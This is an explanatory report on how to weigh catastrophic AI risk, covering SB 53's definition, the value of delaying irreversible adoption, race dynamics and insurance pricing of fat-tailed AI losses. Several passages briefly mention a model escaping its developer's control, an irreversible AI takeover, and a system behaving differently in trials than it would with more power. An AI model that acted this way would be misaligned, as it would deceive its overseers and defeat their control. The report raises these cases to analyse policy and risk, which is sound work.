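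Separate thresholds for casualties and property damage can produce odd results. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would not qualify, but one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property would.

The definition also has no threshold for lost self-government, privacy or culture. A model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could lead to the specified deaths, injuries or property losses. Property includes intangible property, so a theft of very valuable trade secrets could count. But a model that gradually and peacefully took over a public institution's decisions would not meet the definition, however hard the model was to remove. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include legal surveillance.

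These gaps matter less for a law about disclosure than they would for one that allocated a budget among risks. A California State Assembly analysis says SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A company can report one risk of 80 deaths and another of $5 billion in damage without ranking them.

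If the company has enough staff to work on only one of those risks, it does have to rank them, and the definition gives it no way to do that. At $14.2 million per death, the 80 deaths come to about $1.1 billion, so a dollar calculation would favor preventing the property damage if the two incidents were equally likely. Many people would object to that choice. The company could choose without converting deaths to dollars if one safeguard prevented both more deaths and more damage than the other, but here one prevents more deaths and the other prevents more damage.

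One view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that when neither of two options is better, choosing either is justified because neither is worse. This can go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose a government judges that neither strong privacy rules nor a saving of $500 million a year is better, and gives up the rules for the saving. Later it judges that neither the saving nor a weaker set of privacy rules is better, and gives up the saving for the weaker rules. It now has weaker rules than it started with and no longer has the saving. Broome answers that a person who makes the second choice should be willing to disown the first. A government can do that only if it has kept a record of what it gave up the first time and why.

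## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A government that regrets weakening its privacy rules can pass stronger ones, but it cannot recall personal data that have already leaked. An expected-loss figure can hide this difference. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to schedule its staff and another to analyze patients' genes. Each has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $10 million a year, so each has an expected loss of $1 million in its first year. The hospital can replace a faulty scheduling system after a year, but the cost of leaked genetic data continues. Over ten years, the expected loss is $1 million for the scheduling system and $10 million for the genetic one.

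The totals differ because the hospital can act on what it learns about one system but not the other. An analyst therefore has to include later decisions as well as later losses.

Many choices fall between fully reversible and permanent. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer than light-water ones, and initially cheaper to run. But light-water reactors powered the first nuclear submarines, and private companies invested in the same design, which advanced so far that switching became costly.

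### The option to decide later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that postponing an irreversible choice has value when time will bring new information. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out.

Suppose that adopting an AI system now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period it yields 40 with probability 0.8, or −100 with probability 0.2. If adoption is permanent, adopting now is worth

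10 + (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 100) = 22

Waiting gives up the first 10. If society learns the truth in the meantime and adopts only if the system is safe, waiting is worth

0.8 × 40 = 32

If society waits but learns nothing, it will still adopt in the second period, because the expected benefit is positive. Waiting is then worth only 32 − 20 = 12.

The difference between 32 and 12 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible choice. Here it is 20, which equals the expected loss that society can avoid with that information. The correct comparison is between 22 and 32, which favors waiting. An analyst who ignores learning would instead compare 22 with 12 and adopt at once.

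If society could switch the system off after learning the truth, adopting now would be worth 10 + 32 = 42, and there would be no reason to wait. With an even chance of being able to do so, adopting now would be worth 32, the same as waiting. The quality of the information matters as much. If a test during the delay would catch a harmful system only half the time, waiting would be worth 22, and society would gain nothing by waiting.

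The result does not hold in every model. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning favors the flexible choice if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. The result can fail if people strongly prefer steady consumption over time, because keeping options open usually means giving something up today.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, a disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that switched can't switch back.

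Let Q_N and Q_O be a sector's output with the new and old technologies. In the version of the model behind the paper's numerical example, the sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Together they give the yearly chance of becoming trapped. The bracketed term is a trapped sector's loss, which is the old technology's output from then on plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

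Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. In the example, the probability that a disaster is coming (μ) starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

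The paper's most surprising result is that a better technology should spread more slowly, because permanent damage grows along with the technology that causes it. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500. But a year's delay costs only that year's extra output.

This caution comes from the model's assumptions about damage and learning, not from risk aversion. The planner is risk-neutral and maximizes expected output minus expected damage. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, and in the main case it is at least as large as the technology's output. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Learning is also passive, so society discovers the danger at the same rate however few sectors have adopted the technology.

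The long timetable is also sensitive to the assumed numbers. The example assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters would take a risk for no immediate gain. If the new one started 50% better, full adoption would take about 29 years by the formula at the slower growth rate, instead of 43. If a hidden disaster typically surfaced within 5 years instead of 20, full adoption would take about 21 years.

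For AI, the model's weakest assumption may be that years without harm are evidence of safety. In the model, a technology that has been safe for decades will probably stay safe as it improves. But a safe record is much weaker evidence if the danger rises with capability, as the rule of three showed for a changing risk. Society should then adopt AI more slowly than the model suggests, or restart the count of safe years with each major advance.

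### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption of passive learning, which is that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. Researchers can test a medical device in a laboratory, but laboratory tests may not show how students respond to AI tutors over several years or how a social media algorithm changes a society. If people discover such harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing about them by waiting. The table applies this to the earlier example.

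| | Time reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Society can switch back | Adopt now (42 against 32) | Adopt now (42 against 12) |
| Adoption is permanent | Wait (32 against 22) | Adopt now (22 against 12) |

Learning by use can even justify adopting a technology that looks harmful on average. Suppose the damage would be four times the benefit, and next year's benefits count for 90% of this year's. Without any learning, a regulator should allow the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a year of use would reveal the harm and the regulator could then withdraw the technology, the payoffs in Gans's model raise that limit to 39%. (The formula printed in the 2024 draft has a sign error and gives 61%.)

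Society can also adopt the technology partially. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted. If adoption is permanent in the earlier example, the best share is 75%, which is worth 23.25 compared with 22 for full adoption. If a trial in 10% of the economy were enough to show whether the technology is harmful, starting there would be worth 31, nearly as much as learning without any adoption.

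Several recent modeling papers recommend trials of this kind. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers a company that can deploy AI at a large sunk cost, wait, or pay a smaller amount for a pilot that teaches it how to use the technology. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

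In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology reveals its effects but is irreversible, while waiting is safe but postpones the gains. They propose a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who does not know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The proof assumes that the company and the regulator rank risk-free outcomes in the same order and that the company is more willing to gamble.

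A trial is of little use if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so they argue that developers would have to make the system safe on the first critical try. Smaller trials could still reveal warning signs, but only if a system behaves in them as it would with more power.

### Lives lost while waiting

Delay can also do irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that AI far beyond human ability could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and aging. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

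His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

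Those limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research is reducing the risk, waiting another year is better when that year's work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the share of people who would die that year. The next table applies Bostrom's assumptions to a launch that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
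|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | 50% |
| 10% | After 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These results count only people alive now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* instead weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity. Suppose those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if it waits about 38 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. Counting individual deaths reduces the wait to 9 years.

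Bostrom does not claim that his perspective is the only one that matters. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it to argue for acceleration. The reply was that the calculation is one component of a more complex view.

In his fuller models, the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could make rapid progress once they had the actual system to study. Safety tests add a quasi-option value, since developers can launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. But the tests he models are weak, because a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk still passes 80% of the time. If the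 risk stayed constant, it would take about 20 passes in a row for the evidence to favor the 10% figure over the 20% figure by ten to one.

### Sunk costs and competitors

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that companies cannot recover most of what they invest but can often postpone investing until they know more. This can equally be a reason to delay AI deployment or an expensive safeguard.

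Suppose a safeguard costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 100 that has a 20% chance of happening. Buying it now has an expected net benefit of 5. If society will learn whether the danger is real before any harm occurs, it could wait and pay the 15 only if needed, for an expected net benefit of 17. A late safeguard may work less well, but waiting is still better if that safeguard prevents more than 40% of the damage. In a sudden catastrophe, it might prevent none.

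Waiting also does less good if competitors carry on. Suppose one company delays a system that its rival will release anyway, and any damage from the system would fall on everyone. The company gives up its early profits, but society faces the same risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not evidence for either figure. It does show how strongly competition could push companies past the speed that would be best for them collectively. If one company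 slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

Even a coordinated delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Gan's model separates the danger of advancing to a stronger system from the danger of keeping the current one in use, which accumulates every month. If safety research achieves nothing, going slower only adds months of exposure to the current system.

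Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a regulator to keep the monthly risk below about 1% without delaying any advance by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the research must cut the final system's risk by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

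### Facing the same risk every year

A small yearly risk can become a large one over time. If a society faces a 1% chance of permanent ruin every year, its chance of ruin within a century is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a hundred companies each face an independent 1% annual risk of failure, on average one fails in the first year, the other 99 continue, and insurance can spread the loss. A society has no such group to share its loss with, and after one irreversible catastrophe it has no later years in which to make up for it.

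The 63% depends on the yearly risk staying at 1%. If it started at 1% and fell by 5% a year, the chance of ever being ruined would be only about 18%. A high risk that passes quickly can therefore be much less likely to cause ruin than a small risk that never goes away.

An expected-value calculation can take account of this if it covers the whole future. Suppose a technology doubles a society's income but brings a 1% yearly chance of permanent ruin. Over a single year, the gain is far larger than the expected loss, but ruin also destroys all later income. At a discount rate of 2%, the society's future is worth about 50 years of its present income without the technology and 67 with it. At 0.5%, the figures are 200 and 133, so the society should reject the technology.

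The physicist Ole Peters and others make the stronger claim that expected value is often the wrong criterion for someone who faces a series of gambles. Their argument concerns whether the gambles are ergodic, meaning that the average over time for one person matches the average across many people at one time. Suppose a player bets all their wealth on each of a series of coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. After 100 tosses it is about 131 times the starting amount, but the median player has only about 0.5% of the starting amount left, and the average is high because a few players win enormous sums.

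This is a good reason not to maximize expected money when gains and losses compound, but it does not justify abandoning expected utility. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would also refuse the game, since the average change in the logarithm is negative. Economists such as Peter Wakker reply that expected utility does not depend on ergodicity, and that long-run growth can be a poor guide to a single decision.

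The growth criterion assigns a growth rate of minus infinity to losing everything, so it has the same problem as unbounded utility in the dismal theorem. Someone who followed the criterion would accept a certain loss of 99% of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all of it. There may be other reasons to adopt a precautionary rule against ruin, but the arithmetic of repeated risk does not require one.

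### What a corrected calculation leaves open

An analyst can include most of these considerations in an expected-value calculation by adding branches to a decision tree for what society might learn, what it could still undo, how many people would die while it waits and how competitors would respond. Acemoglu and Lensman derive slow adoption, and Koh and Sanguanmoo derive a speed limit, by maximizing an expected value, so caution about irreversible harm does not by itself require a different decision rule.

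The calculation cannot determine whose losses to count, though that choice moved the best launch date from 9 years to 38 in the example above. It also needs a probability that the delay will produce useful information, and for advanced AI there is little evidence to base one on. Like the scenario-based estimates, it omits any harm that nobody has imagined.

Bostrom points out that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers will act on them. In the original example, adopting now was worth 22 and waiting for perfect information was worth 32. Suppose instead that a test catches a harmful system 70% of the time and officials act on a bad result 70% of the time. Waiting then has a 49% chance of preventing the harm and is worth 21.8, slightly less than adopting now.

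## What insurers can price and what they exclude

An insurer asked to cover a risky AI system has to quote a price or refuse, while an official can put off a decision about it. Insurers lose their own money when they misprice a risk, so the risks they refuse are some evidence of where expected-loss calculations stop being useful.

### From expected loss to premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of capital. Capital is money held beyond what the insurer expects to pay out, so that it can still meet claims in a bad year. The investors who supply it want a return, and policyholders pay for that return:

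premium = expected loss + expenses + (required return × capital)

Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 per policy, and expenses might add $30,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year and will face more than 19 less than once every 200 years. To pay every claim in the other years, it needs $190 million, $90 million more than it expects to pay. If investors want a 10% yearly return on that extra $90 million, this adds $9 million, or $9,000 per policy, and brings the premium to $139,000.

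Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% yearly chance of failing for everyone at once. Each company's expected loss is still $100,000. But the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion of extra capital, at a cost of $990 million a year. The premium rises to $1.12 million, about 11 times the expected loss.

Real insurers can use the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and car accidents, which lowers the charge. Even so, catastrophe cover usually costs much more than the expected loss. The economist Kenneth Froot showed in 2001 that US insurers had been paying several times their expected losses for catastrophe reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. A high premium is therefore poor evidence that a disaster is likely. Reading the $1.12 million as an expected loss would overstate the risk elevenfold.

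### Measuring a bad year

The $190 million in the first example is a value at risk (VaR). *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) defines VaR at level p as the smallest amount that has a probability of at least p of covering the losses. European Union rules base insurers' capital requirements on VaR at the 99.5% level over one year.

VaR ignores how large losses get beyond that level. If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4% instead of 1%, the 99.5% VaR would drop from $10 billion to zero, because more than 99.5% of years would bring no claims. Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses over the worst 0.5% of outcomes. In this example, four-fifths of those outcomes would cost $10 billion each and the rest would cost nothing, so the expected shortfall would be $8 billion.

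For Pareto losses with minimum m and tail index α, the two measures are

VaR = m/(1 − p)^(1/α)

expected shortfall = VaR × α/(α − 1), for α above 1

The next table uses a minimum loss of $1 million and the 99.5% level.

| Tail index α | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $14 million | $28 million |
| 1.24 | $72 million | $371 million |
| 1.1 | $124 million | $1.36 billion |
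| 1.0 | $200 million | infinite |
| 0.7 | $1.94 billion | infinite |

Expected shortfall is an average over the tail, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. Value at risk (VaR) is always finite, so Chen and colleagues consider it suitable for infinite-mean losses. But a regulator who relies on VaR avoids the infinity by ignoring how large the worst losses could be.

The problem already comes up in ordinary insurance. Swiss regulators base capital on expected shortfall. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) reports that a standard document for the Swiss solvency test uses α between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses and exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. At α = 1, the expected shortfall is finite only if something, such as a policy limit, caps what the insurer pays.

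### When pooling makes things worse

Insurance normally works because pooling makes losses more predictable. In the first example, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $1 million for one company but about $31,000 for the average across 1,000 independent companies. Each company could pay a share of the total and almost never owe much more than it expected.

Chen and colleagues proved that the usual benefit of diversification reverses for independent Pareto losses with the same distribution and an infinite mean. The average of several such losses is more likely than a single one to exceed any given amount above the minimum. An insurer is therefore less likely to run out of money if it holds one whole loss than if it holds equal shares of two.

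Take α = 1/2 and a minimum loss of $1 million. The chance that one loss exceeds $100 million is

1/√100 = 10%

The average of two exceeds $100 million when their sum exceeds $200 million. In millions, the chance that the sum exceeds t is 2√(t − 1)/t, which gives

2√199/200 = 14.1%

Most of the chance that the average loss exceeds $100 million comes from a single huge loss. There is a 13.7% chance that at least one of the two losses exceeds $199 million, which puts the average above $100 million because the other loss is at least $1 million. Sharing halves the part of a loss that each company bears, but it also exposes each company to the other's disasters, and with tails this fat the extra exposure matters more.

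Averaging n independent losses multiplies the chance of exceeding a very high threshold by about n^(1−α), where α is the tail index, so pooling reduces that chance only when α is greater than 1. With 100 losses, the chance falls to about a hundredth at α = 2 but rises about tenfold at α = 1/2.

The theorem does not imply that every risk-averse person should avoid pooling. Chen and colleagues point out that under the usual risk-averse utility functions, a single loss and the pooled average both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility cannot rank them. The theorem also requires an infinite mean, and estimates for cyber losses differ on whether the mean is infinite.

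Policy limits can make pooling work again, but only if they are low enough. In the two-loss example, capping each loss at $150 million cuts the chance that the average exceeds $100 million from 14.1% to 1.7%, while the chance that a single loss exceeds that amount stays at 10%. Capping each loss at $199 million or more changes neither figure. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that the case against diversification still holds when losses are capped, provided the cap is high enough.

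A limit also makes a policy much easier to price, because the insurer needs to know how often losses reach certain sizes but not whether the mean loss is finite. Suppose an insurer pays the part of a loss between $50 million and $100 million. Its average payment per event is at least $50 million times the chance of a loss above $100 million, and at most $50 million times the chance of a loss above $50 million. At α = 0.7, those bounds are $2.0 million and $3.2 million.

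### What insurers excluded in 2026

Insurers worry most that AI will cause many policies to pay out at once, because a limit caps the payment on each policy but not the number of policies that pay. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but he was more concerned about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. If one widely used model failed, thousands of businesses could file claims together, as in the $10 billion example. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts such events into six families to help insurers add up their exposure.

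Many insurers may already be covering AI losses without having charged for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that existing policies mostly don't price the risk from AI agents. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented may claim on professional liability insurance, and a company that pays a fraudster after a fake video call from its chief executive may claim on a crime policy, even if neither policy mentions AI.

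Insurers have begun to close these gaps with exclusions, which are clauses listing losses a policy does not cover. The most important come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording underlies roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three ISO forms. The table adds a much broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

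| Form | Type of policy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| PC 51380 (Berkley) | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |

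The ISO forms are optional, and an insurer that files one with a state regulator has not necessarily added it to its policies. But some AI exclusions took effect as early as January 2026, and AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have filed their own, according to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

Insurers introduced these exclusions without having suffered heavy losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very limited claims so far. He warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer added that where AI is only a new version of an old danger, nobody will be able to separate its contribution to a loss from other causes. Brokers earn money by arranging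 cover, so they have a reason to oppose exclusions, but the objection is a good one. If an employee follows bad advice from a chatbot and a warehouse burns down, the insurer and the customer could spend years arguing over whether the fire arose from AI.

The forms also exclude losses that insurers could price. A chatbot that defames someone causes a limited loss, and such cases will probably become common enough to estimate. The exclusions depend on the technology involved, not on whether the loss is extreme or shared, so they exclude small, unrelated claims along with the dangerous ones.

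Other insurers sell AI cover separately. Lloyd's of London introduced a product in 2025 for losses from AI hallucinations, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes severity, probability and usage as the starting point for pricing. It argues that AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Limits of that size would cover most corporate losses but only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss.

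### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, one of the largest potential customers, has said publicly that insurance may not be enough. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators on October 26 before selling shares to the public, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*) and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

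Companies put warnings like these in share offerings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the quoted passage is not an estimate of risk, because it gives neither a probability nor a dollar amount. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised some parties compensation without an upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

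Anthropic could pay for a fairly large disaster itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, though the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The AI insurance company AIUC estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS. A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost almost eight times what Anthropic has on hand. Selling new shares would not help much, because the share price would presumably have collapsed.

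Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay what it would owe. Suppose a startup with $20 million in assets runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the startup can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. A purely selfish owner would refuse to spend $300,000 on a safeguard that eliminated the risk.

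Shareholders do not correct this, since they can lose no more than they paid. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The offering price reflects what investors think the company is worth to them, which leaves out any damage the company could never pay for.

### Sharing the largest losses

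Allen (2026) makes four proposals in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents, and licensed independent verifiers would check AI systems. State and federal officials would form a working group before the wording of exclusions is settled. The government would also support a layered scheme for correlated catastrophic losses, based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed nuclear liability in the United States since 1957.

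The US Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor, which could add roughly $15 billion from about 95 reactors. The law limits liability to the sum of these two amounts, and Congress decides what to do about damage above that limit.

The second layer is cheap to maintain because operators pay only after an accident, so nobody has to hold $15 billion in reserve. It also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the total is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and the American layers would cover roughly a tenth of that.

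A similar AI scheme would have far fewer members. Six developers would have to pledge $2.5 billion each to raise $15 billion, and almost $17 billion each to cover AIUC's $100 billion. AIUC expects the wider damage from a catastrophe to reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdraw and investors leave the industry, and that could ruin several of the developers just when they owed the money.

The US terrorism program, which Carpenter wants to adapt for AI, relies more directly on the government. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large certified attack, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its relevant premiums for the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. It charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policies.

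This keeps cover available but does little to reduce the risk. Insurers pay nothing for the government support, whether their customers are careful or careless. That may matter little for terrorism, since the customers do not choose whether to attack, but an AI developer can decide how carefully to test its systems. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues in a public comment to the Treasury that the program does not suit cyber risk, since terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of cyber losses. It asks for a separate federal cyber reinsurance program.

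Catastrophe bonds bring in private money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put, say, $100 million into a secure account and receive regular payments. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes the $100 million; otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, the insurer doesn't have to trust the investors to pay later. Chen and colleagues give some theoretical support for this kind of transfer. In their model, companies with infinite-mean losses gain nothing by sharing them with one another, but both sides can gain if a company passes its losses to outsiders who have none and tolerate risk better.

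Insurers have issued catastrophe bonds for cyber risk since 2023. For AI, investors would need a trigger that nobody could dispute and a believable estimate of how likely it is to be met. The whole market for these bonds is worth only tens of billions of dollars, so it could extend insurers' capacity but not cover a trillion-dollar loss.

### Compulsory insurance and a public insurer

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that developers should have to buy insurance for catastrophic harm. In the startup example, a compulsory policy covering the full $1 billion would cost at least $10 million a year. The owner would install the $300,000 safeguard if the insurer would then cut that premium.

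Trout expects insurers to act partly as private regulators. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), he argues that they benefit from reducing risk because lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Car insurers already offer safety training and monitor how people drive. An insurance requirement might also encourage developers to set up their own insurer specializing in catastrophes, since it would have the strongest reason to study such risks.

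Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for decades without finding out whether its inspections helped. A competitor with laxer standards and lower prices could look just as successful until a disaster happened.

For losses beyond private capacity, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee based on risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward honest answers. The fee would give developers a reason to be careful, which free support after a disaster does not. It could work even for extinction, because developers would pay before any harm occurred.

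The fee would be only as accurate as the probability used to set it. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee should be $1 billion a year if the yearly probability is 0.01%, and $10 billion if it is 0.1%. Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe often differ by more than this factor of ten.

### Punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would instead have courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. Punitive damages are payments beyond what a victim lost, and courts normally award them for especially bad conduct. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* supports expanding them to cover such cases. It also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, so that victims of those harms would not have to prove carelessness.

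Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of a smaller incident that reveals the same danger and costs its victims $10 million. If the developer can be made to pay for the danger only after the smaller incident, the punitive damages should be

$10 million/0.01 = $1 billion

The developer would then expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe it could never pay for.

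American courts would probably not allow that award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 100 times that compensation. At nine times, the developer's expected payment would fall from $10 million to $900,000. A later ruling prevents juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Legislators could create a separate penalty, but a court or regulator would still need to estimate the one-in-a-million chance.

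The size of the award matters less if the developer is judgment-proof, because it cannot pay $1 billion either. Insurance could help pay the award, but some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. If a dangerous system causes no smaller incidents before the catastrophe, the developer never pays anything.

### Whose loss does the premium measure?

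Even a correct premium reflects only the part of the harm that the insurer would pay for. Suppose each incident costs at least $1 million, a policy pays up to $100 million, and no incident can cost society more than $1 trillion. The table compares the insurer's average payment with the average harm, before adding the insurer's expenses or capital costs.

| Tail index α | Insurer's average payment | Average harm | Insurer's share |
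|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | more than 99% |
| 1.24 | $3.8 million | $5.0 million | 76% |
| 1.0 | $5.6 million | $14.8 million | 38% |
| 0.7 | $10.9 million | $208 million | 5% |
| 0.6 | $14.3 million | $626 million | 2% |

When α is 2, the insurer's expected payment is an excellent estimate of the harm. When α is 0.7, the expected payment leaves out 95% of the harm, and it would leave out more than 99% if losses could reach $1 quadrillion. The insurer can estimate its payment well in every row, so a company can get a sensible quote for a risk whose total cost nobody knows.

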